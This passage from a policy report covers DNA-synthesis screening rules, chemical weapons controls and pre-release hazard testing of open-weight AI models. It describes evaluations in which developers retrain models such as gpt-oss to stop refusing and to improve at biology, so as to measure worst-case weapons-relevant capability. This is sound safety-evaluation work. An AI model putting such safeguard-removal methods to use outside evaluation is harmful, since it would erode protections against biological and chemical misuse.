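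NIST's budget may be the policy's most immediate weakness. The policy makes NIST's duties "subject to the availability of funding", and Endy warned that the agency has a great deal to do in a short time without assured money. Suppliers need screeners that NIST has verified, so if testing falls behind, the government will have to delay the deadline, temporarily accept unverified screeners or leave researchers with very few suppliers. Esvelt also expects the policy to add heavily to the work of university biosafety officers.

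A future president could also revise or withdraw the policy at any time, even though it calls for a review at least every four years. President Trump, for example, revoked the Biden order behind the 2024 framework, and his own order of May 2025 then left suppliers waiting for a replacement. A supplier deciding whether to invest in better screening has to consider how long the requirement will last.

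Gronvall also objects that the policy applies only within the United States and that some routes to a dangerous pathogen need no ordered DNA. AI-designed sequences can also strain screening tools, though Zakaria and colleagues report that major providers have updated their methods in response.

### Bills that would cover the whole American market

Congress could close the gap for private buyers. In January 2026 Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced S. 3741, the U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). Wherever the buyer's money comes from, the bill would cover anyone who makes and sells synthetic nucleic acids to people in the United States, and anyone who sells them equipment for making these acids, including resellers.

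The bill would give the Commerce Department a year to write binding rules. Suppliers would have to check sequences against a government list and verify customers. They would also need a way to submit information about potentially concerning orders to a shared system that protects customers' privacy. Auditors would test suppliers at random intervals, and a supplier that failed would get a grace period to fix the problem before losing its certification. Commerce would have to review the rules at least every two years, twice as often as the minimum under NSTM-6.

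Several provisions are meant to limit the burden. Universities with good records could receive faster review, and Commerce would exempt clearly harmless products from customer checks. Many supporters of screening, like industry, want to keep access easy. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) include cheap, easy access for legitimate customers among their conditions for success by 2030.

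The bill would let the Attorney General sue individual violators for up to $500,000 and companies for up to $750,000. It creates no criminal offence. As introduced, it also sets no minimum sequence length or record-keeping period, so Commerce would have to set both.

A second bipartisan bill, H.R. 10197, reached the House on 31 August 2026. Its official purpose is to improve the security of nucleic acid synthesis "in interstate and foreign commerce", and the House referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). NTI sees strengths in both bills and wants their sponsors to combine them into one that covers every supplier, reseller and manufacturer of benchtop machines.

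Neither bill is close to becoming law. As of 30 April, the American Institute of Physics' legislative tracker, *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), showed that S. 3741 had one co-sponsor and had seen no action since its introduction. By 12 November, NTI was aiming for a combined law early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then lapse, and their sponsors have to reintroduce them.

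So far Congress has found it easier to agree on how to screen orders than on requiring anyone to do it. H.R. 3029, a weaker bill that concerns technical standards, has gone further, moving from the House to the Senate on 21 July 2026, according to BillTrack50's *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* (2025). The House Science Committee's *The Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* presents the bill as a way to strengthen biosecurity "without regulation", through voluntary standards.

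### The open letter of June 2026

The delay is not due to a lack of industry support. An open letter published on 3 June 2026 asked Congress to make screening mandatory for both suppliers of synthetic nucleic acids and makers of synthesis machines. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which advises Congress, counted 69 signatories, including the chief executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind (NSCEB, 2026). Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) identifies the first two as Dario Amodei and Sam Altman. According to the Congressional Research Service, some members of the gene synthesis consortium also signed.

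*Open Letter* (2026), published in full by GEN and organised by two Washington think tanks, the Institute for Progress and the Foundation for American Innovation, calls on Congress to act on screening in its current session. It also calls on states to consider their own requirements, in line with existing federal and industry guidelines. The signatories called the evidence on current AI-related biological risk "genuinely mixed". They argued that AI systems are improving quickly and may erode the knowledge barriers to biological weapons, but that the case for screening does not depend on any particular view of AI. They also asked for mandatory records of orders and sequences, because knowing that investigators can trace an order deters misuse.

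AI executives give up very little by supporting a duty that other companies will carry out, and their support may even reduce pressure for rules on their own products. Their signatures are still useful evidence of what the AI industry would accept. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's DeepMind all backed mandatory screening, even though their companies disagree about publishing model weights. Anthropic, unlike the other two companies, did not sign the July letter on open models.

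Support from DNA manufacturers counts for more, because they would bear the costs. The largest also have a commercial reason to support a mandate, since they already screen and it would impose the same expense on competitors that do not. Mehta and Hopkins warn of regulatory capture, in which established companies shape rules that smaller ones struggle to afford to follow. Public standards and cheap third-party screening would reduce this danger, since a small supplier would not have to build its own system.

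### Rules in other countries

The European Commission proposed the most demanding of these rules in December 2025, as part of its Biotech Act. All businesses that make or sell nucleic acids in the EU would have to screen orders and report suspicious transactions, and benchtop machines would need built-in screening. Member states would audit suppliers according to risk. Mehta and Hopkins expect adoption in 2027. The maximum penalty would be 5% of a company's annual global revenue, which exceeds the American bill's $750,000 for any company with revenue above $15 million.

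The United Kingdom's October 2024 guidance is similar in scope, including its coverage of benchtop machines, but is voluntary. New Zealand's Gene Technology Bill would create offences for suppliers that fail to comply and let regulators write detailed screening rules. By spring 2026 the bill had stalled, mainly because of a dispute over its provisions on genetically modified organisms, and the screening requirement was delayed with it.

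China had no national screening rule or guidance as of spring 2026, but two of its large manufacturers, BGI and Tsingke Biotech, belong to the gene synthesis consortium and attest that they screen orders. If Beijing decided to legislate, it could start from existing practice at major companies. Mehta and Hopkins partly attribute the lack of policy in China and India to weaker ties with American officials working on the issue. This explanation gives little weight to those countries' own priorities.

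| Jurisdiction | Rule or proposal | Who would have to comply | Status | Main sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | NSTM-6 | Federally funded buyers and their certified suppliers | Issued November 2026; full force October 2027 | Loss of federal funding |
| United States | S. 3741 | All who sell to people in the US | Not enacted | Civil damages up to $750,000 |
| European Union | Biotech Act | All who make or sell in the EU | Proposed; adoption expected in 2027 | Up to 5% of global revenue |
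| United Kingdom | Screening guidance | Nobody; voluntary | Published October 2024 | None |
| New Zealand | Gene Technology Bill | Suppliers and makers of benchtop machines | Stalled by spring 2026 | Penalties for offences |
| China | No national rule | Nobody; some large companies screen voluntarily | No policy as of spring 2026 | None |

These jurisdictions do have a common technical reference in ISO 20688-2, which the International Organization for Standardization published in 2024. It covers the production and quality control of synthetic genes and longer gene fragments. Zakaria and colleagues describe it as the first globally negotiated technical standard with requirements for screening orders. An ISO standard is binding only if a government adopts it or a contract requires it, but negotiators could refer to this one instead of writing their own technical text.

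### What an international duty would say

Most of the necessary terms already appear in these national rules and bills. A workable agreement could have five:

1. Each state requires every company on its territory that makes or sells synthetic nucleic acids or benchtop synthesizers, including resellers, to screen customers at home and abroad.
2. Screening meets a common minimum, based on ISO 20688-2. It covers sequences of 50 or more nucleotides and includes customer verification, human review of matches, reports to a national authority and records kept for eight years.
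3. Each state certifies its suppliers after independent testing, and the other parties recognise its certificates unless they have evidence that a supplier is failing.
4. Buyers in every participating state may purchase only from certified suppliers, wherever those suppliers are.
5. New benchtop machines refuse any job that an approved screener has not authorised.

The first term is wider than S. 3741, which covers sales to people in the United States. If every state copied that approach, suppliers could still sell without screening to customers in countries that had no rule. NTI wants the combined American bill to cover sales to foreign customers for the same reason. Making the exporting state responsible would extend screening to buyers in countries that never join.

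Agreeing on a minimum standard is hard because suppliers and regulators use different lists of sequences, length limits and criteria for escalating an order, so the same request can pass in one place and fail in another. An agreement could begin with a core list that every state accepts and let each state add to it. The details should go in a technical annex that the parties can update every two years, because ratifying a new treaty each time the technology changed would take too long.

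Zakaria and colleagues also warn that if states treat the most advanced practices as the minimum, suppliers with little money or expertise may drop out. They recommend starting with basic sequence checks, simple customer verification and record-keeping, then strengthening them over time. But a certificate accepted in every market has to meet the same standard everywhere, or suppliers can get certified wherever the requirements are weakest. One solution is to let states join with basic screening at home and give international recognition only to suppliers that meet the full standard.

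Under mutual recognition, a supplier would not need a separate audit for every country it sells to, but governments would have to trust each other's inspectors. Mehta and Hopkins note that mistrust can already keep China and the United States from sharing information about suspicious customers. The United States might refuse to rely on a Chinese certificate, and China might refuse to let American testers inspect its suppliers. Both could accept tests by a body in a third country that uses common methods and publishes whether each supplier passed.

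Reporting could cause a similar dispute. Under NSTM-6, verified screeners report flagged orders directly to federal authorities, so a Chinese supplier that wanted American certification might have its screener sending information to the FBI. An international agreement would work better if screeners reported to the authority in the supplier's own country, which would have a duty to alert other governments when an order points to a threat on their territory. This would be slower and would depend on governments passing on warnings about their own citizens.

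The agreement's effectiveness depends mostly on its ban on buying from uncertified suppliers. Without the ban, a state that imposed strict screening would mainly push determined buyers towards foreign companies. NSTM-6 already applies such a ban to federally funded buyers, but extending it to everyone would require border checks and penalties for private purchasers. A universal ban could also look like disguised protectionism if most certified suppliers came from a few rich countries. Mehta and Hopkins suggest notifying screening requirements under the World Trade Organization's rules on technical barriers to trade, so that other governments can examine and challenge them.

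Without help, a purchase ban would be unfair to scientists in countries that have no certified supplier, who might have to wait longer or pay more for ordinary materials. The parties could phase in the ban and provide free screening tools and training. S. 3741 already includes technical assistance for suppliers with ambiguous results, and an international agreement could extend this help to companies in poorer countries.

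### Spreading the rule without a treaty

Countries with large markets can impose much of this on foreign suppliers without an agreement. Mehta and Hopkins estimate, using figures from a market-research company, that the United States buys around 30–40% of the world's synthetic DNA. A foreign supplier that wants to sell to federally funded American researchers will need certification under NSTM-6. Once it has paid for a screener and trained its staff, it may find it simpler to use the same procedure for all its customers. Buyers in countries with no screening law would then face the same checks.

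If Congress extended the duty to private buyers, foreign suppliers would need certification to sell to anyone in the United States. Mehta and Hopkins think a rule for the whole American market could plausibly reduce risk from roughly half of global orders. That estimate assumes suppliers would also screen customers outside the United States, and nobody has yet observed how they respond. NSTM-6 alone covers less. If half of American purchases used federal money, for example, it would directly cover 15–20% of the world market.

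A European law would strengthen the effect, because giving up two large markets to avoid screening would cost a supplier much more than giving up one. If the two sides recognised each other's certificates, a supplier would need only one audit to sell in both markets, which would make compliance cheaper. Mehta and Hopkins suggest negotiating mutual recognition through existing trade forums, with ISO 20688-2 as the shared reference. China could join by recognising the same certificates, without signing a treaty on AI or accepting any limit on its models.

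Market access has little influence over companies that sell only at home. Zakaria and colleagues cite IBBIS data in which 69 of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide had publicly identifiable screening. This understates how many orders are screened, because the largest companies generally screen and some smaller ones may do so without advertising it. But a supplier with no American or European customers has no commercial reason to start screening, and an attacker would prefer such a supplier. Its own government would have to impose the duty. In many of these countries, nobody has opposed screening because the question has never come up.

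## Is there a similar control point for chemical weapons?

No chemical purchase offers a control point like an order for synthetic DNA, although the CWC's inspectors and detailed rules for industry make it a stronger treaty than the BWC. A DNA supplier can check the order itself for dangerous sequences. A chemical distributor also knows what it is selling, but many of the chemicals that can be used to make weapons are lawfully sold in large quantities for products such as plastics, pesticides and medicines. The distributor therefore learns little from the order and has to judge the buyer.

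### How the Chemical Weapons Convention controls chemicals

The Convention defines a chemical weapon mainly by its purpose. Under the general purpose criterion, any toxic chemical or precursor (an ingredient for making one) is a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds a type and quantity that fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, medicine, research and protection against chemical weapons. A flask of a toxic chemical is therefore a chemical weapon if its owner means to poison someone, even though a factory can lawfully store tonnes of the same substance.

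The criterion also covers molecules that nobody has made yet, including any that an AI model might suggest. A case in early 2026 showed its breadth, when five European governments told the OPCW that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny had been poisoned with a toxin. In his reply, reported in OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026), the Director-General said that using any toxic chemical to kill or harm people makes it a chemical weapon, whatever its origin or method of production.

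Inspectors could not check what every chemical in a national industry is meant for, so the treaty also sorts known agents and precursors into three lists, called schedules, by the risk they pose and how much lawful industry uses them. Members must declare plants that handle scheduled chemicals above set quantities, as well as larger plants that make other organic chemicals, with some exceptions. OPCW inspectors visit some of the declared sites, and made 200 such visits in 39 countries in 2025.

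| Category | What it covers | Main rule | Inspections in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Schedule 1** | Warfare agents and close precursors with little or no peaceful use | Small amounts only, for research, medicine or protection | 11 |
| **Schedule 2** | High-risk chemicals with limited commercial use | Declaration above a threshold; no trade with non-members | 49 |
| **Schedule 3** | Chemicals that industry makes in large quantities | Declaration above a higher threshold; end-use assurances for exports to non-members | 10 |
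| **Other production facilities** | Larger plants making unscheduled organic chemicals | Declaration above a threshold | 130 |

Nearly two-thirds of the visits went to plants in the last category, whose equipment a government could in principle convert to weapons production. A member that suspects another of cheating can also demand a challenge inspection at short notice anywhere on the other's territory, but no member did so in the treaty's first 25 years.

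Negotiators designed this system to detect state programmes, and inspectors would rarely notice a small group. Stopping such a group is mainly the job of national authorities, since the Convention requires each member to pass criminal laws and regulate its industry. In the same statement, the Director-General called national implementation "the most effective preventive measure".

Members can update the schedules without renegotiating the treaty. In 2019, after a poisoning in the English city of Salisbury, they agreed by consensus to the first additions to Schedule 1, even though some governments were accusing each other of breaking the treaty. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands made one proposal, and Russia made the other.

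Money is now a bigger problem than the text. The OPCW planned 210 industry inspections for 2026 and 241 for 2027. Rampling, speaking for Britain in *Statement to the 111th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*, asked members to restore the level of 241. In October, Koblentz (2026) warned in *Chemical Security Is National Security* that a halt in American funding was putting the agency's work at risk. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reports that by 23 November the OPCW was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because of unpaid American contributions. The new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, said she would have to suspend planned operations from 1 December unless overdue payments arrived soon, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *禁止化學武器組織總幹事：財務陷入困境 可能自12月1日起暫停部分工作* (2026). A new duty that relied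 on more OPCW inspections would be hard to carry out in these conditions, so the work would fall to national regulators.

### Why chemical orders are harder to screen

The IBBIS data cover more than 700 DNA suppliers worldwide. In 2023 the United States alone had about 45,000 facilities that produced, used or stored hazardous chemicals, according to GAO's *Chemical Security*, a September 2026 report by Congress's audit office. The second figure is not a count of suppliers, since many of those facilities buy chemicals and sell none, but a rule on chemical sales would still have to accommodate all of them as lawful customers.

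Chemicals also change hands more often than synthetic DNA. A manufacturer may sell to a distributor, which sells to a smaller dealer or through an online marketplace, and with each resale the manufacturer knows less about who the final buyer is. DNA usually goes straight from the manufacturer to the laboratory that ordered it. A DNA supplier can also hold a suspicious order for review without much harm to anyone else, whereas a late delivery of a bulk chemical can stop a production line.

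Sellers can easily recognise a listed chemical because they already label products by name and registry number, but so many innocent customers order it that dangerous buyers are hard to pick out. Suppose sellers of one listed chemical handle 1 million orders a year, and ten come from people planning an attack. A check that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1% of the rest produces about 10,000 false alarms. Now suppose private individuals place only 10,000 of the orders, including all ten dangerous ones. The same check, applied only to private buyers, still catches nine and produces about 100 false alarms.

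Police could follow up the second set of reports but probably not the first. These numbers are invented, and the narrower check works only if attackers do not pose as businesses. The example still shows why the most developed rules on chemical sales treat private and business customers differently.

### Supply rules that already exist

Export controls are the oldest of these rules. The Australia Group, founded in 1985, is an informal arrangement through which 42 countries and the European Union agree on lists of chemicals, biological materials and equipment that should need an export licence. Members also consult each other before approving a sale that another member has refused. The Group has no treaty and cannot punish anyone. Its lists bind exporters only once a government has written them into national law.

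Resolution 1540 gives these controls some legal support, because it obliges every state to control exports of weapons-related materials. *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation* (Smith, Brockmann and Bromley, 2026) describes the Group's lists and guidelines as a practical supplement to that obligation. The United States, the United Kingdom and France belong to the Group, but China and Russia are outside it and control chemical exports under their own laws. Export licences also don't cover sales within a single country.

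The European Union regulates domestic sales through its 2019 regulation on explosives precursors, which has applied since February 2021. The regulation binds companies directly in every member state. Private individuals may not buy the most sensitive chemicals above set concentrations unless their country offers licences and has granted them one. Sellers must check a business customer's identity, trade and intended use, and keep the record for 18 months. Sellers and online marketplaces must report suspicious transactions to the national authorities within 24 hours, and companies must report significant thefts and losses.

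EU legislators wrote this regulation to prevent homemade bombs, so its list is a poor guide to toxic chemicals. But the same kinds of controls can cover both explosives precursors and poisons. Under Britain's Poisons Act, as amended, private buyers need a licence for certain listed poisons as well as for explosives precursors, and sellers must report suspicious purchases of either.

The United States instead regulated the places that hold dangerous chemicals. Under the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS), which began in 2007, facilities reported their holdings to the Department of Homeland Security. The department's cybersecurity and infrastructure agency, CISA, later ran the programme and had designated about 3,200 facilities as high-risk by 2023. Each had to write a security plan that met 18 standards on matters such as fences, access and background checks. Inspectors were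 supposed to visit every two years. CISA was also checking about 500,000 workers and visitors against the government's terrorist watchlist, which private companies cannot consult.

Congress let the programme's legal authority expire on 28 July 2023. Axios (2023) reported that the House had voted 409–1 to renew it, but that Senator Rand Paul blocked quick passage before the Senate left for its summer recess. CISA's *CFATS Announcement* told facilities that the agency could no longer inspect them, make them report their chemicals or require them to follow their security plans.

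The rules had not been reinstated by September 2026. GAO found that owners of high-risk sites now decide for themselves what security they need, and that CISA cannot collect the information needed to identify those sites. A voluntary programme, ChemLock, offers free advice and training. The number of CISA staff available for chemical security fell from 214 in fiscal year 2024 to 52 in 2025, and the agency cut back on-site assessments.

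GAO recommended that CISA at least offer voluntary watchlist checks. The old checks had cost about $500,000 a year, or roughly a dollar for each person covered when the programme ended. CISA disagreed. Its officials had said that a voluntary scheme could attract an unpredictable number of facilities and would involve handling sensitive personal data.

Industry associations supported the programme. According to MCAC's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards Program Expires as Senate Leaves for Summer Recess*, the National Association of Chemical Distributors had pressed Congress to keep it, and the trade publisher 3E has since reported that industry associations want it back. These associations represent companies that had already paid to comply, so their support may not extend to new duties. Still, the episode is a warning for DNA screening laws. The programme was binding and had broad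 political and industry support, but it lapsed because it had an expiry date and one senator objected.

### What the OPCW has done about AI

The OPCW began substantial work on AI in 2024, when it held a global conference with Morocco in Rabat. According to a later OPCW note (2025), participants wanted the benefits of AI to reach all regions and to help developing countries carry out the Convention. In January 2025, a temporary working group of the agency's Scientific Advisory Board started a one-year study of AI. Its 15 members came from 14 countries. China hosted one of its three main meetings, in Shanghai, and the United States and the European Union helped pay for the work.

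Making chemical weapons has historically required long practical experience as well as precursors and equipment. OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in March with 16 consensus recommendations, found that AI tools can now lower the technical barrier to planning how to make a chemical. If this is right, controls on materials and equipment become more important.

Most of the recommendations concern the agency's own use of AI. The group wants software to help staff process declarations, train inspectors and identify chemicals from instrument readings. It also suggests using AI to look for dangerous chemicals missing from the schedules, which could help members update the lists. The results would need careful protection, because a catalogue of such chemicals would be useful to anyone seeking chemical weapons.

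Other recommendations deal with misuse. The group asked the OPCW to monitor automated laboratories and to keep a current list of companies that offer AI tools for planning chemical synthesis, with special attention to publicly available tools that do not verify their users. The OPCW would then tell those companies about the risks and encourage safeguards. To help national authorities recognise misuse, the group also asked for a list of warning signs, such as purchases of toxic chemicals without a legitimate reason or unusual patterns of requests to a design service.

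Unusual requests are a useful warning sign only when the AI tool is hosted. Sellers can spot and report a suspicious purchase even if the buyer used a downloaded copy, provided they know what to look for and whom to tell.

None of the 16 recommendations would restrict publishing weights or place a new legal duty on states. The group accepts that the OPCW has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI, but thinks the agency could contribute to certification standards. The recommendations' limited scope probably made consensus easier. The report is therefore evidence that Chinese and Western experts can work together on AI and chemical weapons, but much weaker evidence that their governments would accept binding rules.

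When the Executive Council met in March 2026, the Scientific Advisory Board still had to formally adopt the report, and the Director-General had to endorse it. Germany welcomed the recommendations and a new post of AI Advisor, and said it looked forward to concrete steps (Korczynski, 2026, *Statement of Dr. Nikolaus J. Korczynski*).

### Which further duties are plausible

The closest chemical counterpart to a DNA supplier is a contract synthesis firm, which makes molecules to order. The firm must know a molecule's structure to make it, so software can compare each request with the schedules before work starts. The firm could also apply the other steps of DNA screening, such as checking customers and keeping records, and have a chemist review any close match. Many customers are drug companies and universities that would pass these checks easily.

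Automated laboratories that take instructions over the internet, known as cloud laboratories, could come under the same duty. The OPCW working group warned that monitoring purchases of chemicals and equipment may give only a partial picture when customers can have experiments done remotely. But the laboratory's operator receives each job in digital form and handles all the materials, so it is a possible checkpoint. The group cites a 2025 RAND study that identified only 15 organisations running such laboratories. It also lists measures that companies offering AI synthesis tools could take, including identity checks and filters that block prohibited designs.

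Screening made-to-order molecules would still be less reliable than screening DNA. The schedules cover far fewer chemicals than the general purpose criterion, and toxicity predictions for new molecules are uncertain, so reviewers would have to make more judgements.

These firms will probably object mainly on grounds of confidentiality. An unpublished molecule may be a drug company's most valuable secret, and its contractor will not want to send the structure to a shared database or a foreign government. Regulators could address much of this concern by letting firms run approved software on their own computers and report only the orders that remain suspicious. The CWC already makes a similar concession to industry in its annex on protecting confidential information.

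For ordinary chemical sales, mandatory reports of suspicious purchases are more realistic than screening every order. The European and British rules provide a model. The 1988 UN convention against drug trafficking, a nearly universal treaty, already obliges its parties to monitor trade in listed drug precursors and to have manufacturers and sellers report suspicious orders. All five permanent members of the Security Council have joined it, so they have already accepted, for drugs, much of what a rule on weapons precursors would require.

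Sellers of cheap chemicals would probably object to the cost of training staff and checking customers. They might also fear liability for failing to report, or losing business to online dealers who ignore the rules. A short list of chemicals, a focus on private buyers and legal protection for reports made in good faith would reduce these problems. Covering online marketplaces as well as shops, as the EU does, would make competition fairer.

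States can impose these duties through national law while leaving developers free to publish model weights. Governments could compare statistics on licences and reports without seeing anyone's AI systems, although a low number of reports could mean either few suspicious purchases or little effort by sellers. The burden would be less even because China has the world's largest chemical industry. A duty on every sale would cost China more in total than it would cost any rival, but limiting the duty to private buyers and contract firms would narrow the difference.

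The CWC's Conference could, without a new treaty, adopt common guidelines on customer checks and reports of suspicious purchases as a way for members to meet their existing duty to regulate industry. The Conference decides by consensus where possible and otherwise by a two-thirds majority, so no state has a veto. Guidelines would be weaker than a treaty amendment, because a government that ignored them could argue that it was meeting its obligations in another way. National laws would have to make the checks and reports binding, and other members could then compare those laws with the guidelines.

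### How far the DNA model carries over

DNA screening carries over well to molecules that a company makes to order. It carries over in part to listed chemicals that private individuals buy, where a licence or a report can replace checking the order itself. Very little of it applies to bulk trade between businesses, which has to rely on site security, export licences and attentive sellers. Each of these depends on human judgement more than DNA screening does.

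Chemical controls have a stronger legal basis than DNA screening. The CWC already covers every toxic chemical and binds almost every state, whereas states would have to write an international duty to screen DNA nearly from scratch. The quickest gains are therefore likely to come from applying existing chemical law to new kinds of supplier. Cloud laboratories are a good place to start, because a rule adopted while there are only a few operators would be easy to introduce and would already apply to companies that enter the market later.

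## Can testing before release be required without restricting weights?

Governments can require developers to test open-weight models for hazards without restricting weights, as long as a bad result does not bar publication. Such a duty may change very little, because a developer that finds a dangerous capability may publish the model anyway, whereas a DNA supplier can refuse a dangerous order. The value of a testing duty therefore depends on what the tests can detect and on who learns the results in time to act.

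### What a hazard evaluation has to include

The developer of a hosted model can test it as customers will use it, with refusals and monitoring in place. For an open-weight model, Tse and colleagues recommend testing the most a well-resourced user could get out of the weights. Attackers who cannot retrain a model themselves might still download a copy that someone else has altered.

A thorough evaluation starts with knowledge tests, which are its least expensive part. The developer asks the model sets of questions, such as finding the mistake in a laboratory procedure, and compares its score with that of people with doctorates in the field. Most of the questions test harmless skills that stand in for those an attacker would need. A high score shows that the model has expert knowledge, but a novice might still be unable to use its answers in a laboratory.

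The developer then asks other available models the same questions. Without that comparison, nobody can tell how much the release would add to what attackers already have.

Studies with people come closer to measuring uplift. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a study at Amazon whose volunteers had some scientific education but no expertise. Some planned a simulated attack with a model's help, and others used only public tools such as a search engine. Specialists graded the plans without knowing which group had written them. Such studies are slow and expensive, so a developer is unlikely to repeat one for every release.

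The last part matters most for open weights, because the developer retrains the model to comply with every request and to perform better in the dangerous field, then repeats the knowledge tests on the retrained model. Tse and colleagues also want developers to repeat the affected tests after any material change to the training data, the model's tools or the form of release.

### Two published evaluations

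OpenAI ran an evaluation of this kind before it published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. They retrained gpt-oss to stop refusing requests and to improve at biology, and let it search the web.

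The team used OpenAI's "High" level as its threshold. A model reaches this level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The team used eight sets of questions, half of them from SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit. It compared the results with those of o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already placed below High, and of up to three Chinese open-weight models.

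On OpenAI's four tests, the retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one and scored lower on the other three. On SecureBio's tests, it did about as well as o3 on average and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's model. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the retrained model had not reached High. OpenAI also found that, on most tests, some existing open-weight model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level, and it published the weights.

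On one set of questions, the ordinary version of gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained version did better than the experts. A tester who had examined only the ordinary version would have badly underestimated the model's abilities.

Wallace and colleagues did not retrain the other open-weight models, so they probably overstated how much gpt-oss added. All eight tests concerned biology, so the study offers little direct evidence for its conclusion about chemical weapons. OpenAI also asked outside reviewers to consider only attackers within its assumed budget, which excluded cases such as a biology company that retrains the model extensively for legitimate work and then publishes the result.

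METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed OpenAI's method for testing gpt-oss under a nondisclosure agreement (METR 2025). It made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI counted nine as adopted. METR could not get an answer on the most important one, which concerned the thresholds for the "High" capability level. OpenAI said it had set these internally in advance, but it disclosed neither the thresholds nor the reasoning behind them. Outsiders can therefore see how gpt-oss scored without knowing what score would have stopped the release.

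Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) covers a smaller model built for programming. Meta asked whether publishing the model would make biological or chemical weapons easier to develop than existing open-weight models already did. Meta compared it with Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3-Coder and gpt-oss-120b.

| Test | Code World Model | The three other models | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
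| Hazard-related knowledge, biology | 78.1% | 83.2–86.4% | Not reported |
| Hazard-related knowledge, chemistry | 64.6% | 65.9–76.5% | Not reported |
| Finding mistakes in laboratory procedures | 17.7% | 12.5–25.0% | Not reported |
| Troubleshooting in molecular biology | 32.7% | 38.5–47.4% | 33.0% |
| Troubleshooting in virology | 23.8% | 25.7–40.7% | 22.0% |

Code World Model scored lowest on every test in the table except the one on laboratory procedures, where only gpt-oss scored higher. Meta rated the risk "moderate" and published the weights.

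Meta did not test a version of the model retrained for harm. It assumed that malicious users would not be experts in language models, but they would not need to be if a single expert shared an altered copy. Meta acknowledges that such a test would be valuable and intends to explore it. The low scores make it fairly unlikely that the test would have changed the decision, but nobody outside the company can check.

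### How small risks add up

Code World Model roughly matched human experts in virology and molecular biology, yet Meta could conclude that it added no risk because models already in circulation did better. Judging a release by its marginal risk is appealing because blocking a model that offers attackers nothing new would deprive its users of it without protecting anyone.

But every release changes the standard for the next one. In Meta's virology test, gpt-oss scored 40.7%, while the other two comparison models scored 25.7% and 27.3%. A new model that scored 38% would have been far above those two, but its score would have looked unremarkable once gpt-oss was available.

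Suppose 20 out of 100 novices can complete a harmless stand-in task with help from the best open-weight model, and regulators accept any release that raises this number by no more than 4.

| Release | Novices who succeed | Increase over the previous model | Increase since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20 | | |
| First | 24 | 4 | 4 |
| Second | 28 | 4 | 8 |
| Third | 31 | 3 | 11 |
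| Fourth | 35 | 4 | 15 |
| Fifth | 39 | 4 | 19 |

Each of the five releases passes, but together they nearly double the number of novices who succeed. Five companies in different countries could have made these releases, each truthfully reporting a small effect. A fixed ceiling of 30 would have stopped the third release.

For this reason, Bengio and colleagues argued in the 2025 edition of their report that companies or regulators must set a stable level of tolerable risk before they measure marginal risk against it. Wallace and colleagues likewise advise developers to consider absolute as well as marginal risk.

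Comparing an open-weight model with closed ones creates a similar problem. Tse and colleagues propose the most intensive testing for releases that exceed the most capable closed models and lighter testing for those well below them. This saves effort, but a model that trails this year's best closed model may still be more capable than last year's. The comparison also understates the risk of open weights, because a closed model's developer still controls access to it.

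A fixed ceiling solves the problem of accumulation, but a government that enforces it by stopping releases is restricting weights. The ceiling could instead trigger other defences. In Tse and colleagues' framework, whether a capability is tolerable depends partly on how well society can withstand its misuse, and they list mandatory DNA screening among the protections. States could agree to review their screening rules within a set time after any model reaches a stated level. Somebody would have to keep a common record of test results, since no single developer sees all of them.

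### Four strengths of duty

Laws on testing can ask for very different things.

| Duty | What the developer must do | Can it publish after a bad result? |
|---|---|---|
| Test | Run the evaluation and keep a record | Yes |
| Test and publish or notify | Also publish the results or send them to a government before release | Yes |
| Test and mitigate | Also take specified steps to reduce the hazard | Yes, after taking the steps |
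| Withhold above a threshold | Keep the weights private if the result crosses a line | No |

A duty to withhold models because of their test results restricts weights. A law that forbids publishing models above a certain test score uses a different criterion from one that forbids publishing models above a certain size, but it has the same effect on the developer. Governments that reject licences for weights would have the same reasons to reject a duty to withhold.

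A company can still adopt such a rule for itself. The framework from Concordia AI and Z.ai suspends publication of any model that crosses a red line for biological, chemical or other severe risks (the "red zone"). For models in the "yellow zone" below that, it recommends a staged release or access for approved users only.

A duty to mitigate can also become a weight restriction. If the law requires a developer to reduce risk to an acceptable level, and no available measure can do so once the weights are public, the developer cannot lawfully publish them. To avoid this, the law has to prescribe steps, such as filtering the training data, and let the developer publish after taking them. A duty to notify the government before release needs a similar limit, such as a fixed 30-day wait, because an open-ended review could delay publication indefinitely.

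### Whether the weaker duties change anything

Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 in August 2026 is an example of testing before release when publication remains the developer's choice. The company presented the model on 14 August but held back the weights because, it said, the model had become better at finding security flaws than planned, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026). It published the weights on 28 August, after what it described as two additional weeks of safety evaluation (IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026)). Approved security partners had tested the model before the weights were published.

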